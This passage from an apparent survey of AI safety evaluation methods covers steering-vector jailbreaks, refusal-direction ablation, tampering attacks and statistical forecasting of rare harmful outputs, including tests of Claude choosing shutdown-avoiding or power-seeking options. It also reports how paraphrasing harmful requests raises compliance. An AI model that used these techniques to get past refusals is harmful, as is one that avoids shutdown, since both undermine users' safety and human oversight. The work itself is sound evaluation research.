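The same vector can also push a model's responses to different prompts in opposite directions, so its average effect is a poor guide to how it will affect the response to a particular prompt. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2 7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. The average effect was in the intended direction, but steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions overall, and for 3% to 50% of those in each set.

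Braun and colleagues also used seven prompt formats to build vectors for the same behaviour. The cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the formats worked about equally well on average. Repeating the procedure in the same format with a few hundred examples gave almost identical vectors, so the differences came from the format rather than the choice of examples. There may therefore be no single vector whose strength measures how close a model is to a behaviour.

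Poor vectors may explain many failures to steer. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured how cleanly the examples used to build a vector separate into two groups:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here μ is the difference between the two groups' average activations, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances within each group. If the averages are 4 units apart and each group has a total variance of 8, the ratio is 1. If each variance doubles to 16, the ratio falls to 0.5. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the vector changed the model's answers.

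Bhattarai and Alhanai then made artificial activations in which they knew the feature's true direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched that direction. This suggests that steering often fails because the examples gave a bad estimate of the direction, though they stress that the link in real models is only a correlation.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such link. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between separation and steering success was −0.045. But they did not divide the difference by the variation within each group, and they scored free-form answers rather than choices between two options. Both results could hold if the ratio predicts steering success better than the raw difference does, or if success is easier to predict on multiple-choice questions. An evaluator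 would still be unwise to rely on the ratio for the long harmful answers that matter most.

### When random directions work

A random push can break refusals if it is large enough. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to models that had refused every harmful request in their test, and compliance rose to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. Their pushes ranged from 25% to 200% of the average activation length, compared with 6% for the nudge. This difference in size explains why random pushes did so little in most of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Researchers who use large pushes must therefore report how well random ones work before attributing the effect to a particular direction.

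In one experiment, Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 random vectors on 100 harmful requests. When the added vector was 75% as long as the activation, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer 4.6% of the time, while its accuracy on a general knowledge test dropped by less than 1%. The 4.6% rate is measured over random vectors, which no user's prompt would add.

Averaging random vectors can turn these weak effects into a stronger attack. The attack averages 20 random vectors that had each made a model comply with a request for bomb-making instructions, then scales the result to length one. On the other 99 requests, this vector raised Falcon3-7B's compliance from 5.7% to 63.4%. Across models, the average gain was about fourfold. This probably works because the successful vectors share a small component that promotes compliance, while their other components are unrelated and partly cancel when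 averaged. Rescaling the average then makes the shared component about √20, or 4.5, times larger than in a single vector.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into directions that often match recognisable concepts. Of 1,000 features, 817 drew a harmful answer to at least one of the 100 requests. A vector with an independent 4.6% chance of success on each request would succeed at least once in 100 about 99% of the time, so this count does not show that the features are more dangerous than random vectors.

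Their practical test is more worrying. They used a public interface from the company Goodfire to steer Llama-3.1-8B along a feature for "brand identity", which got the model to write a scam email. Such an interface gives outsiders one of the powers of white-box access even if the weights aren't released.

Steering towards meaningful but unrelated traits can also change how often a model refuses. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits such as openness and sycophancy and tested them with simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait, the jailbreaks' success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. In five of the six models, this change correlated strongly with the overlap between the trait's vector and the refusal direction (−0.92 to −0.95). The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no such relation.

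By contrast, Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between their harmful features and a known refusal direction. They suggest that steering disturbs the earlier computation that produces a refusal. They steered very strongly, so the two groups may have observed different mechanisms. Either way, making a model comply by steering it towards a trait doesn't show that the trait has much to do with compliance.

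Searching for the most effective push, as in the bounded attack, comes closer to measuring the model than testing any one prepared vector does. Like a search for prompts, it gives only an upper bound, in this case on the length of the shortest push that works, because the search may have missed a shorter one.

### Predicting text attacks from tampering

The strongest evidence that internal tests can predict how well prompt attacks will work comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They compared six model tampering attacks, which change a model's activations or weights, with five text attacks on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Most of the versions were checkpoints from eight unlearning methods, meant to remove knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology. They measured an attack's success by how much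 it raised the model's score on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge.

The better of two kinds of fine-tuning restored at least as much knowledge as the best text attack in 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied text attacks that the other researchers hadn't seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as these attacks in 60 of the 65 models. An evaluator who assumed that text attacks could recover as much knowledge as fine-tuning would rarely have underestimated the attacks in this experiment.

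Such an estimate can be too pessimistic to be useful, though. Fine-tuning recovered more than 30 percentage points from every leading method that left the model generally useful. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 harmless biology texts recovered more than 25 points. If fine-tuning breaks almost every model, it will seldom understate the danger, but it will do little to show which models are hard to break with text.

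Che and colleagues therefore also asked whether tampering results help to rank models. They used linear regression to predict the success of the most effective text attack on each model from the results of other attacks. With four text attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77. When the four could include tampering attacks, it rose to 0.83, which increased the variance explained from about 59% to 69%. Tampering added useful information, but text attacks alone provided most of the predictive power. The text attacks' results correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, generally more strongly than with tampering results.

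The attacks that best predicted text results were not always the most powerful. The success of pruning, which deletes the least important weights, and of fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text still correlated clearly with the success of the AI Security Institute's attacks. Other tampering methods predicted it less well. Success on one biology test only weakly predicted success on a different one from the institute, once Che and colleagues controlled for the general correlation between the two tests.

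It is uncertain how far this extends to refusals. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on nine variants of Llama-3-8B. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the text attacks, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between their results. Tampering results did correlate well with those of Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack. All the models in both experiments came from Llama-3-8B, and many of the 65 were successive checkpoints from the same training run, so they amount to far fewer independent cases.

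Tampering can also take much less compute than searching for prompts. In these experiments, a fine-tuning attack needed at most a few dozen training steps, while GCG needed at least 5,120 runs of the model. A developer can therefore use tampering as an early warning, even for a model that the public will reach only through text. If fine-tuning quickly restores the dangerous knowledge, the developer has good reason to keep looking for prompts that do the same. A model that resisted fine-tuning would be more reassuring, but the only unlearning method that withstood most of the attacks also badly damaged the model's general abilities.

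## Forecasting rare behaviour from a sample of queries

Tampering tests can show that a dangerous behaviour is easy to restore, but not how often it will occur. The developer has to run queries to estimate that, and can usually run far fewer before release than the model will receive afterwards.

Suppose one query in 10,000 is dangerous, meaning that the model's chance of answering it harmfully exceeds some threshold. The chance that at least one of n independent queries is dangerous is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n. A test of 1,000 queries therefore has only a 9.5% chance of including a dangerous query, but the chance rises to 99.995% over 100,000 queries after release.

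In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use the results of a small test to predict how a model will behave after release. Most of them work at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's Claude models. For each query they measured the query-level risk, which they call the elicitation probability. A model may refuse two queries even though the elicitation probability is one in a billion for the first and one in 50 for the second. Queries like the second help to predict the highest elicitation probabilities in a larger sample.

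### Why the highest probability grows predictably

The highest elicitation probability in a sample can only rise as the sample grows. In a sample of n queries, it is typically around Q(n), the level that one query in n reaches. Forecasting means measuring Q(n) for small n, such as 100, and extending the trend to large n, such as 10,000.

Probabilities are awkward to extrapolate because they can't exceed 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each elicitation probability p into a score with no upper or lower limit:

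ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, and a probability of one half has a score of 0.37. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to them:

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The share is about 1/1,000 for the highest-scoring of 1,000 queries and about 1/100 for the tenth highest. The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the forecast score, −(log n + b)/a. The researchers then convert this score back into a probability.

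The line means that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that among 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability of producing the behaviour is 10^-6 and the highest is 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Continuing the line gives a forecast for the highest probability of 10^-2.67 (0.2%) among 10,000 queries and 10^-1.78 (1.7%, or about one in 60) among 100,000, even though no query in the test had more than a one in 10,000 chance.

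Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distribution. In the Gumbel family, the share of draws above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line.

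The theory doesn't determine which family applies to these scores. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's prediction error falls steadily as the logarithm of the computation rises. They expected a similar pattern because drawing more queries and keeping the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy justifies trying the line but doesn't prove that it holds, and they leave testing the other families to future work.

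The fit also assumes that the worst queries after release follow the same trend as those in the test. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret password would break this assumption, because the ten highest scores among ordinary queries contain no information about the password.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their first experiments, on misuse, Jones and colleagues wrote 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, each with a short harmful answer containing one key word. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful then wrote 100,000 queries per question to try to draw out the answer. The researchers discarded queries that already contained the key word, since a real attacker wouldn't know it.

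In most of these experiments, the behaviour was the exact harmful answer or its key word, because one run of the model is enough to calculate the probability of a fixed text. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared its forecasts with results for up to 90,000 queries. For aggregate risk, they reused queries and compared forecasts with results for up to 500,000. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

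| Quantity forecast | Meaning | Error, top-ten line | Error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Highest elicitation probability among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | Share of queries above a chosen threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | Chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. In a larger test, with 900 test queries and 90,000 later ones, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Underestimates matter more here than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared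 with 72% for the bell curve.

Aggregate risk can be high even if the risk from each query is low. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 50,000 chance of drawing the harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 86%.

The probability of one exact sentence understates the danger, since many other sentences give the same information. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing the key word. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Reusing the highest probability from the test would have been wrong by a factor of about three. When the highest probability was below one half in the test but above it later, the forecast was above one half 75% of the time.

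These forecasts covered a shorter range, up to 10,000 queries. They also required generating a million answers, 100 for each of 10,000 queries. The key word is an imperfect sign of harm, since a refusal that mentions it would count as harmful.

In a second set of experiments, with no attacker, Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and law. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 107 two-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Each system prompt counted as a query, and the elicitation probability was the probability of choosing the misaligned option. The line's forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Forecasts are most useful when no system prompt in the test made the misaligned option the likelier one, and in those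 cases the errors were 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the bell curve.

This result is relevant to models that misbehave without being asked to. However, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does during a long task.

The longest forecasts the researchers checked covered about three orders of magnitude, from 100 queries to 90,000. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover six. They argue that this only extends the same line a little further on a logarithmic graph, but nobody has checked it at that scale. When they used forecasts to decide which of two models should write attack prompts, the forecasts were slightly too high, and the error grew with the length of the forecast. The researchers also assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but real attackers change their prompts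 when the first ones fail.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton, then at the Alignment Research Center, stated the underlying problem formally. Take a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a yes-or-no property C of the model's output. The task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for x drawn from D

using far fewer runs of the model than it would take to see the event. They used greedy decoding, so each input either produces the event or doesn't, and all the randomness comes from D. The quantity is therefore the rate R(D) for a model that always gives its most probable answer.

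The budget was 65,536 runs. An event with a probability of 10^-10 has about a seven in a million chance of appearing at least once in that many runs, and one with a probability of 10^-20 has a far smaller chance. The count would almost certainly be zero for both, so a method that distinguishes them must use something other than the count.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, one that makes the event common, and then corrects for the change. If an input is 100,000 times more likely under the new distribution than under D, each hit on it counts as only 1/100,000 of a hit. Suppose 10% of the new draws produce the event and all of them carry that weight. The estimate is then 0.1 × 10^-5, or one in a million. (An evaluator can also make the answers, rather than the inputs, more likely by steering the model.)

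Wu and Hilton tried two versions. One adjusts each token's probability separately, and the other takes a random walk through possible inputs, using gradients to propose token swaps much as GCG does. So a method built to find jailbreaks can also help measure how rare they are, as long as the tester can calculate each input's probability under both D and the new distribution.

The other family, activation extrapolation, can estimate an event's probability without finding any input that produces it. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the activations or the scores for each possible next token, fits a distribution to them and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the event. The better of the two versions splits each final activation into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then turns 65,536 real samples into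 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Wu and Hilton tested all four methods on tiny language models with one, two or four layers. They drew the inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or random hexadecimal characters. They used each method to estimate the probability that the model would produce a particular next token, choosing tokens whose true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model 4.3 billion times on each distribution.

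On average, both importance sampling methods did better than both extrapolation methods at every model size. For the four-layer model, the typical error was a factor of about 5 for the random walk and 9 for the better extrapolation method. Guessing the best single constant for every token would have given a factor of 14. The researchers calibrated each method on tokens whose true probabilities they knew, which an evaluator couldn't do for an event whose probability can't be measured.

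Importance sampling fails when it can't find an input that triggers the behaviour, a weakness that extrapolation might avoid. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 binary digits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, so importance sampling would return zero. But anyone who treats the code as random can estimate its probability at about 2^-256. A secret password is similarly hard to find by searching. So far, extrapolation hasn't solved this problem in practice. The better version of extrapolation performed worse than importance sampling even with many more samples, because its two parts weren't really independent.

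The experiments are also very different from harmful conversations. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, and a developer worried about a particular output token could filter it out.

### Reaching a rare failure in steps

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often rare behaviours occur in models that they can reach only through text. Their method, RARETRAP, can use any severity score that a program can calculate from the answer. They scored answers by length and repetitiveness. Very long or repetitive answers waste computing power, which costs money, but they aren't dangerous advice.

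The method needs a distribution of prompts that it can sample from and explore gradually. Eshra and colleagues build one from a second model, the surrogate, usually the small open model Qwen3-0.6B. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. To make a prompt, a program draws 200 random numbers from a standard bell curve, and a fixed formula turns them into 40 points in the surrogate's embedding space, with a spread that reflects that of the real tokens. The program then replaces each point with the nearest real token and joins the 40 tokens into text. The prompt is typically a jumble of characters from several scripts, with no clear request.

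Answers of 20,000 tokens or more may be too rare to sample directly, so RARETRAP approaches them through a series of shorter lengths. If L₁ < L₂ < L₃ < 20,000, then

P(length ≥ 20,000) = P(≥ L₁) × P(≥ L₂ given ≥ L₁) × P(≥ L₃ given ≥ L₂) × P(≥ 20,000 given ≥ L₃)

The program starts with 1,000 random prompts and sets L₁ so that the longest 100 answers reach it. It then makes small random changes to the numbers behind those 100 prompts. If a changed prompt draws an answer of at least L₁, the program moves to it; otherwise it keeps the old one. A further rule makes moves to less probable numbers less likely, which keeps the sample faithful to the original distribution. Nine steps from each of the 100 prompts bring the total back to 1,000, all with answers of at least L₁. The longest 100 of these set L₂, and the process repeats until at least 100 answers reach 20,000 tokens. Engineers have used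 this approach, called subset simulation, since 2001 to estimate small probabilities of failure.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the three intermediate lengths were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last set of 1,000, 335 answers reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about one prompt in 3,000. This took 1,000 queries at the start and 900 at each of three further levels, 3,700 in all. The same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced 1.2 such answers on average, with a 29% chance of none.

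| Model and reasoning effort | Length counted as failure | Estimated rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 tokens | 0.023% | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 tokens | 0.034% | 3,700 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 tokens | 1.31% | 1,900 |

In nearly every GPT-5.4 answer that hit the limit, hidden reasoning used up all the tokens and the user would have received no text.

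GPT-5.4's rate at 20,000 tokens is 39 times Claude's, but the two models ran at different effort settings, and more reasoning effort probably means longer answers. The provider's safety filter also blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude. If every long answer came from the 27% that got through, the rate among those would be about 0.12%, still less than a tenth of GPT-5.4's. The filter alone can't explain the difference, but the effort setting might.

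Eshra and colleagues checked the method by running it five times in each of four set-ups where direct sampling was also practical. In every set-up, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered.

They also warn that tied scores can bias the result. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers reach the length the program picks as its next level, because many are exactly that long. The true conditional probability is 0.3, but the formula still multiplies by 0.1. In one set-up with only 100 random numbers per prompt, the program picked the same length for two levels in a row, and they reported no estimate.

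### A different set of prompts gives a different rate

Hardly anyone sends a chatbot 40 tokens of mixed scripts, so a rate of one in 3,000 for such prompts is almost no help in estimating how often customers will see a runaway answer. Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

The choice of surrogate also has a large effect on the rate. When NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B served as its own surrogate, 54.5% of prompts drew answers of at least 20,000 tokens, compared with 0.9% when Qwen3-0.6B was the surrogate. For Mistral-7B, the same change raised the rate from 1.9% to 9.0%. None of these is a model's true rate, because a rate depends on the distribution of prompts as well as the model.

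The forecasts of Jones and colleagues also depend on the distribution of queries, although their prompts are readable. One Claude model wrote all the misuse queries in the main experiments from one set of instructions, and different instructions would have produced different queries. A developer who wants to predict behaviour after release can instead draw test queries from real traffic.

Comparisons between models can still be useful if every model answers the same prompts with the same settings. For example, with each model as its own surrogate, Nemotron looked nearly 30 times worse than Mistral, but the two models answered different prompts. On the shared prompts, Mistral's rate was about ten times Nemotron's.

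Even a fair comparison of two models' failure rates holds only for the distribution of queries used. Suppose model A fails on 1% of coding requests and 10% of medical ones, while model B fails on 5% and 2%. If 90% of requests are about coding and the rest are medical, A fails on 1.9% overall and B on 4.7%. If 90% are medical, A fails on 9.1% and B on 2.3%, so B is now the safer model. One model is safer under every distribution only if there is no prompt on which it fails more often than the other model.

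In the few cases that Eshra and colleagues tested under more than one shared distribution, the models stayed in the same order but the ratio between their rates changed. Qwen3.8-27B produced overlong answers 55 times as often as Nemotron-3.5-Lightning with one surrogate and 13 times as often with another. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning had the higher rate of repetition under both surrogates, at 5.7% against 5.0% under one and seven times as high under the other. Changing the length of the prompts had a similar effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B produced overlong answers about 14 times as often as Qwen3-14B on 20-token prompts and about 300 times as often on 80-token prompts. The DeepSeek model had the higher rate at every length they tried, but a ratio such as 300 means little without the prompt length.

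A developer can also use the rate under an artificial distribution to check a repair. Eshra and colleagues suggest training the model on the prompts that drew the worst answers, then measuring the rate again under the same distribution. If the rate falls, the repair has worked on prompts of that kind. But the model may have learned only to give short replies to that surrogate's jumbled text, so the developer should also measure the rate with a different surrogate and on readable prompts.

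## Using a steered model to estimate how often the unsteered one does harm

The rates that Eshra and colleagues estimated depend on a distribution of prompts. But a single fixed prompt also has a failure rate, called the query-level risk, because the model samples its answers. Angell and colleagues first measured this risk by brute force, sampling 10,000 answers from five open models to each of 313 plain harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They sampled at temperature 1, which means picking each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. A small judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

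| Model | Requests answered harmfully in one greedy reply | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also affects which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per request, and to more requests after that.

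Like an attack success rate, the right-hand column counts requests rather than answers. A request with a risk of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted. A request with a risk of one half is 5,000 times as likely to harm someone on each try, but its chance of being counted rises only to nearly 100%.

The number of successes counted also depends on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sampled 100 answers from Llama 2-7B to each of 50 plain harmful requests, none of which had succeeded with a single answer. After 100 answers, phrase matching counted all 50 requests as successes, while a judge model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted only 25. Some of the answers were incoherent or had nothing to do with the request.

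However, false alarms probably don't explain most of the results for the Llama and Qwen models. If the judge wrongly flagged every model's refusals equally often, false alarms could account for at most 17.9% of requests, the figure for Olmo.

### Drawing from one model and weighting for another

To use less computation than brute force, Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to answers, whereas Wu and Hilton had applied it to prompts. They drew answers from an unsafe version of the model, called the proposal, and corrected for the difference between it and the original model.

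Let p(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives the answer y to the prompt x, and g(y | x) the probability that the proposal gives it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw n answers from the proposal.
2. Have the judge mark each one as harmful or not.
3. Give each harmful answer the weight p(y | x) / g(y | x), and every other answer a weight of zero.
4. Add up the weights and divide by n.

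To find p and g, the evaluator runs both models over the finished answer and, for each model, multiplies the probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens. An answer turns up in a fraction g of the draws and counts for p/g each time, so on average it contributes p. Adding these contributions over all harmful answers gives the original model's query-level risk.

Suppose the original model has two possible harmful answers to a request. It gives answer A with probability 0.00008 and answer B with probability 0.00002, so the risk is one in 10,000. The steered model gives A 20% of the time and B 40% of the time. Each A then has a weight of 0.00008/0.2 = 0.0004, and each B a weight of 0.00002/0.4 = 0.00005. In 500 draws from the steered model, A should appear about 100 times and B about 200 times. The weights add up to 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct risk. With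 500 draws from the original model, the evaluator would have had a 95% chance of seeing neither A nor B.

The steered model did harm 60% of the time in this example, but that figure doesn't estimate anything about the original model. This is the main difference from the steering experiments described earlier, which reported how often the steered model complied.

Transluce's propensity bound averages the logarithm of the same ratio. Averaging the ratio itself gives an estimate that is correct on average, though the estimate from any one batch of answers can be far off.

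To make the proposal for harmful requests, Angell and colleagues partly removed the refusal direction, which they found with Arditi and colleagues' method. A steering strength λ of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and a strength of 1 removes the direction completely. They often used a strength below 1.

### Why a stronger push can give a worse estimate

A stronger push makes harmful answers more common, but they may not be the ones the original model would give. Suppose that, in the example, it makes the proposal give B 90% of the time and A only once in 100,000 draws. A batch of 500 then has a 99.5% chance of containing no A. The roughly 450 Bs give an estimate of 0.00002, which is five times too low. In the rare batch that does contain an A, that one answer has a weight of 8 and raises the estimate to about 0.016, which is 160 times too high. Although almost every batch gives a wrong estimate,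 the average over all possible batches is still correct.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the number of draws needed is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here, D is the average of log(p/g) over the original model's harmful answers, after rescaling p so that the probabilities of those answers add up to one. A D of 7 requires about 1,100 draws, and a D of 12 requires about 163,000. With far fewer draws, the estimate is usually too low, which makes a model look safer than it is. The spread of the weights within a batch is an unreliable warning of this problem. In the example, a batch containing only Bs and harmless answers contains no evidence that A exists.

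*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates how often versions of Qwen3-8B write insecure code. It makes these failures more common by changing next-token probabilities directly, leaving the activations alone. With moderate steering, all 35 estimates of the unsteered rate were within a factor of three of direct counts. With stronger steering, the typical error was a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. A single piece of code had accounted for 99.1% of the corresponding estimate under moderate steering, and it didn't appear among the 1,024 samples drawn under stronger steering.

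Angell and colleagues used two techniques to keep the proposal close to the original model. The first is mixing, which blends the two models' probabilities at every token:

g_mix = (1 − α)g + αp

If α is 0.1, the original model can't give any token more than ten times the probability that the mixture gives it. This limits how much one token can inflate a weight. It also ensures that the proposal can produce every answer the original model can.

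The second technique is switching, in which the steered model writes the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest. After the switch, p and g are the same for each token, so the rest of the answer doesn't affect the weight. Without switching, small differences compound over a long answer. If each token is 5% less likely under the original model than under the proposal, a 200-token answer is about 28,500 times less likely. Switching suits refusals, which depend largely on the opening words.

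Angell and colleagues chose the steering strength, α and the switching point together using the cross-entropy method. They drew trial answers to a tenth of the requests under randomly chosen settings and weighted the harmful ones to represent the original model's harmful answers. They then picked the setting that made these weighted answers most probable. This method therefore tends to select a proposal that gives the same harmful answers as the original model, rather than one that is harmful more often. It can also score new settings using the existing answers. With 500 samples per request, the chosen setting had a lower error for every model than the other steering strengths they tried.

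### How many samples it saves

Angell and colleagues report that their method matches estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 1,000 steered answers per request, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 direct samples. They say 500 are enough to estimate risks of around one in 10,000. Even with twice as many samples as the steered method, direct sampling found a non-zero risk for far fewer requests.

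Finding a good proposal also takes work. Angell and colleagues used one proposal for all the requests to a model, so the work per request is small in a large test, but an evaluator interested in a single prompt would have to do all that work for one prompt.

They also tested the method on harmless requests, where the misbehaviours were sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (making up facts). They used 20 questions for each, chosen to invite the misbehaviour. One asked about the mating habits of the fictional Pacific Tree Octopus, and Llama-3.1-8B sometimes answered with a Latin name and a habitat. Here they steered by adding a vector for the trait instead of removing the refusal direction. An answer counted only if a larger judge model found it coherent as well as sycophantic or hallucinated, which excluded gibberish caused by steering. The method was at least as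 accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It helped most with sycophancy, the rarer of the two misbehaviours.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, claim a larger reduction in samples for a rival method. They blend the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy with its refusal direction removed. They then measure compliance at several blends where it is fairly common and extend the trend to the original model. They tested how well this separates requests that the model answers at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never answers. The method matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples, and it beat importance sampling. But they drew their importance samples straight from the altered copy, with no mixing, switching or choice of strength, so the comparison is weak evidence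 about the tuned version.

Reichherzer and colleagues made a fairer comparison. Their own method, ALE, takes one batch of answers at a moderate steering strength and uses the token probabilities of the failures to calculate how quickly the failure rate changes with that strength. It then extends this trend back to the unsteered model. On short code expressions, importance sampling with a proposal chosen by the cross-entropy method was the most accurate, with a typical error of a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for ALE. However, it needed about 56,000 judged answers, including those used to choose the proposal, while ALE needed about 14,000.

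Importance sampling was sometimes very inaccurate on whole functions, which can fail in several ways. For one task, none of the failing programs found by direct counting appeared among the amplified failures, and the importance-sampling estimates were 60 to 80 times too low. ALE was within a factor of 1.4 on that task but about eight times too low on another. Reichherzer and colleagues note that steering activations with mixing and switching might have found failures that their own amplification method rarely produced.

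These savings matter when a developer wants to know whether a repair worked. In one example from Reichherzer and colleagues, 2,000 answers from a model usually contained no failures, both before and after it was trained to write secure code. They needed a few hundred thousand direct samples to confirm that the training had made the failure rarer.

### The same request in 25 other wordings

When measuring the risk of one prompt takes less compute, it becomes practical to measure many. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each request, without instructing it to make them get past refusals. Grok-3 declined to paraphrase four requests that touched on biosecurity, which left 309 requests.

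Rephrasing "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" as "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" raised Phi-4's estimated risk from about one in a million to 0.19, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.0002 to 0.45. A different paraphrase raised Llama-3.1-8B's from about one in ten million to 0.28.

These are the highest of 25 noisy estimates, so they tend to be too high. Angell and colleagues therefore sampled 100 answers directly from the original models for each of 100 requests, using first the original wording and then the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk.

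| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Requests with a harmful answer, worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Wording does have a large effect, though its exact size in the Phi-4 example is less certain. Even if 10,000 direct samples were all harmless, the original wording could still have a risk of about 3 in 10,000. Depending on that risk's true value, the paraphrase could have raised it about 600-fold or 200,000-fold.

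Not every paraphrase keeps the original's exact meaning. One changed "spy on people" to the milder-sounding "monitor individuals". But the xenophobia paraphrase is no milder than the original and doesn't disguise it.

At a risk of 0.19, an attacker would need about five tries on average to get a harmful answer. An attacker who didn't know which paraphrase worked could send all 25 of them 20 times each. Those 500 queries would have at least a 98% chance of drawing a harmful answer from Phi-4, without a jailbreak or special skill. This puts a low upper limit on K for that request.

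The rate among ordinary users depends on how often they use each wording, which nobody measured. If people used the 25 paraphrases equally often and only one of them carried any risk, the average risk would be 0.76%. An evaluator who tested only the original wording would have reported a rate of one in a million.

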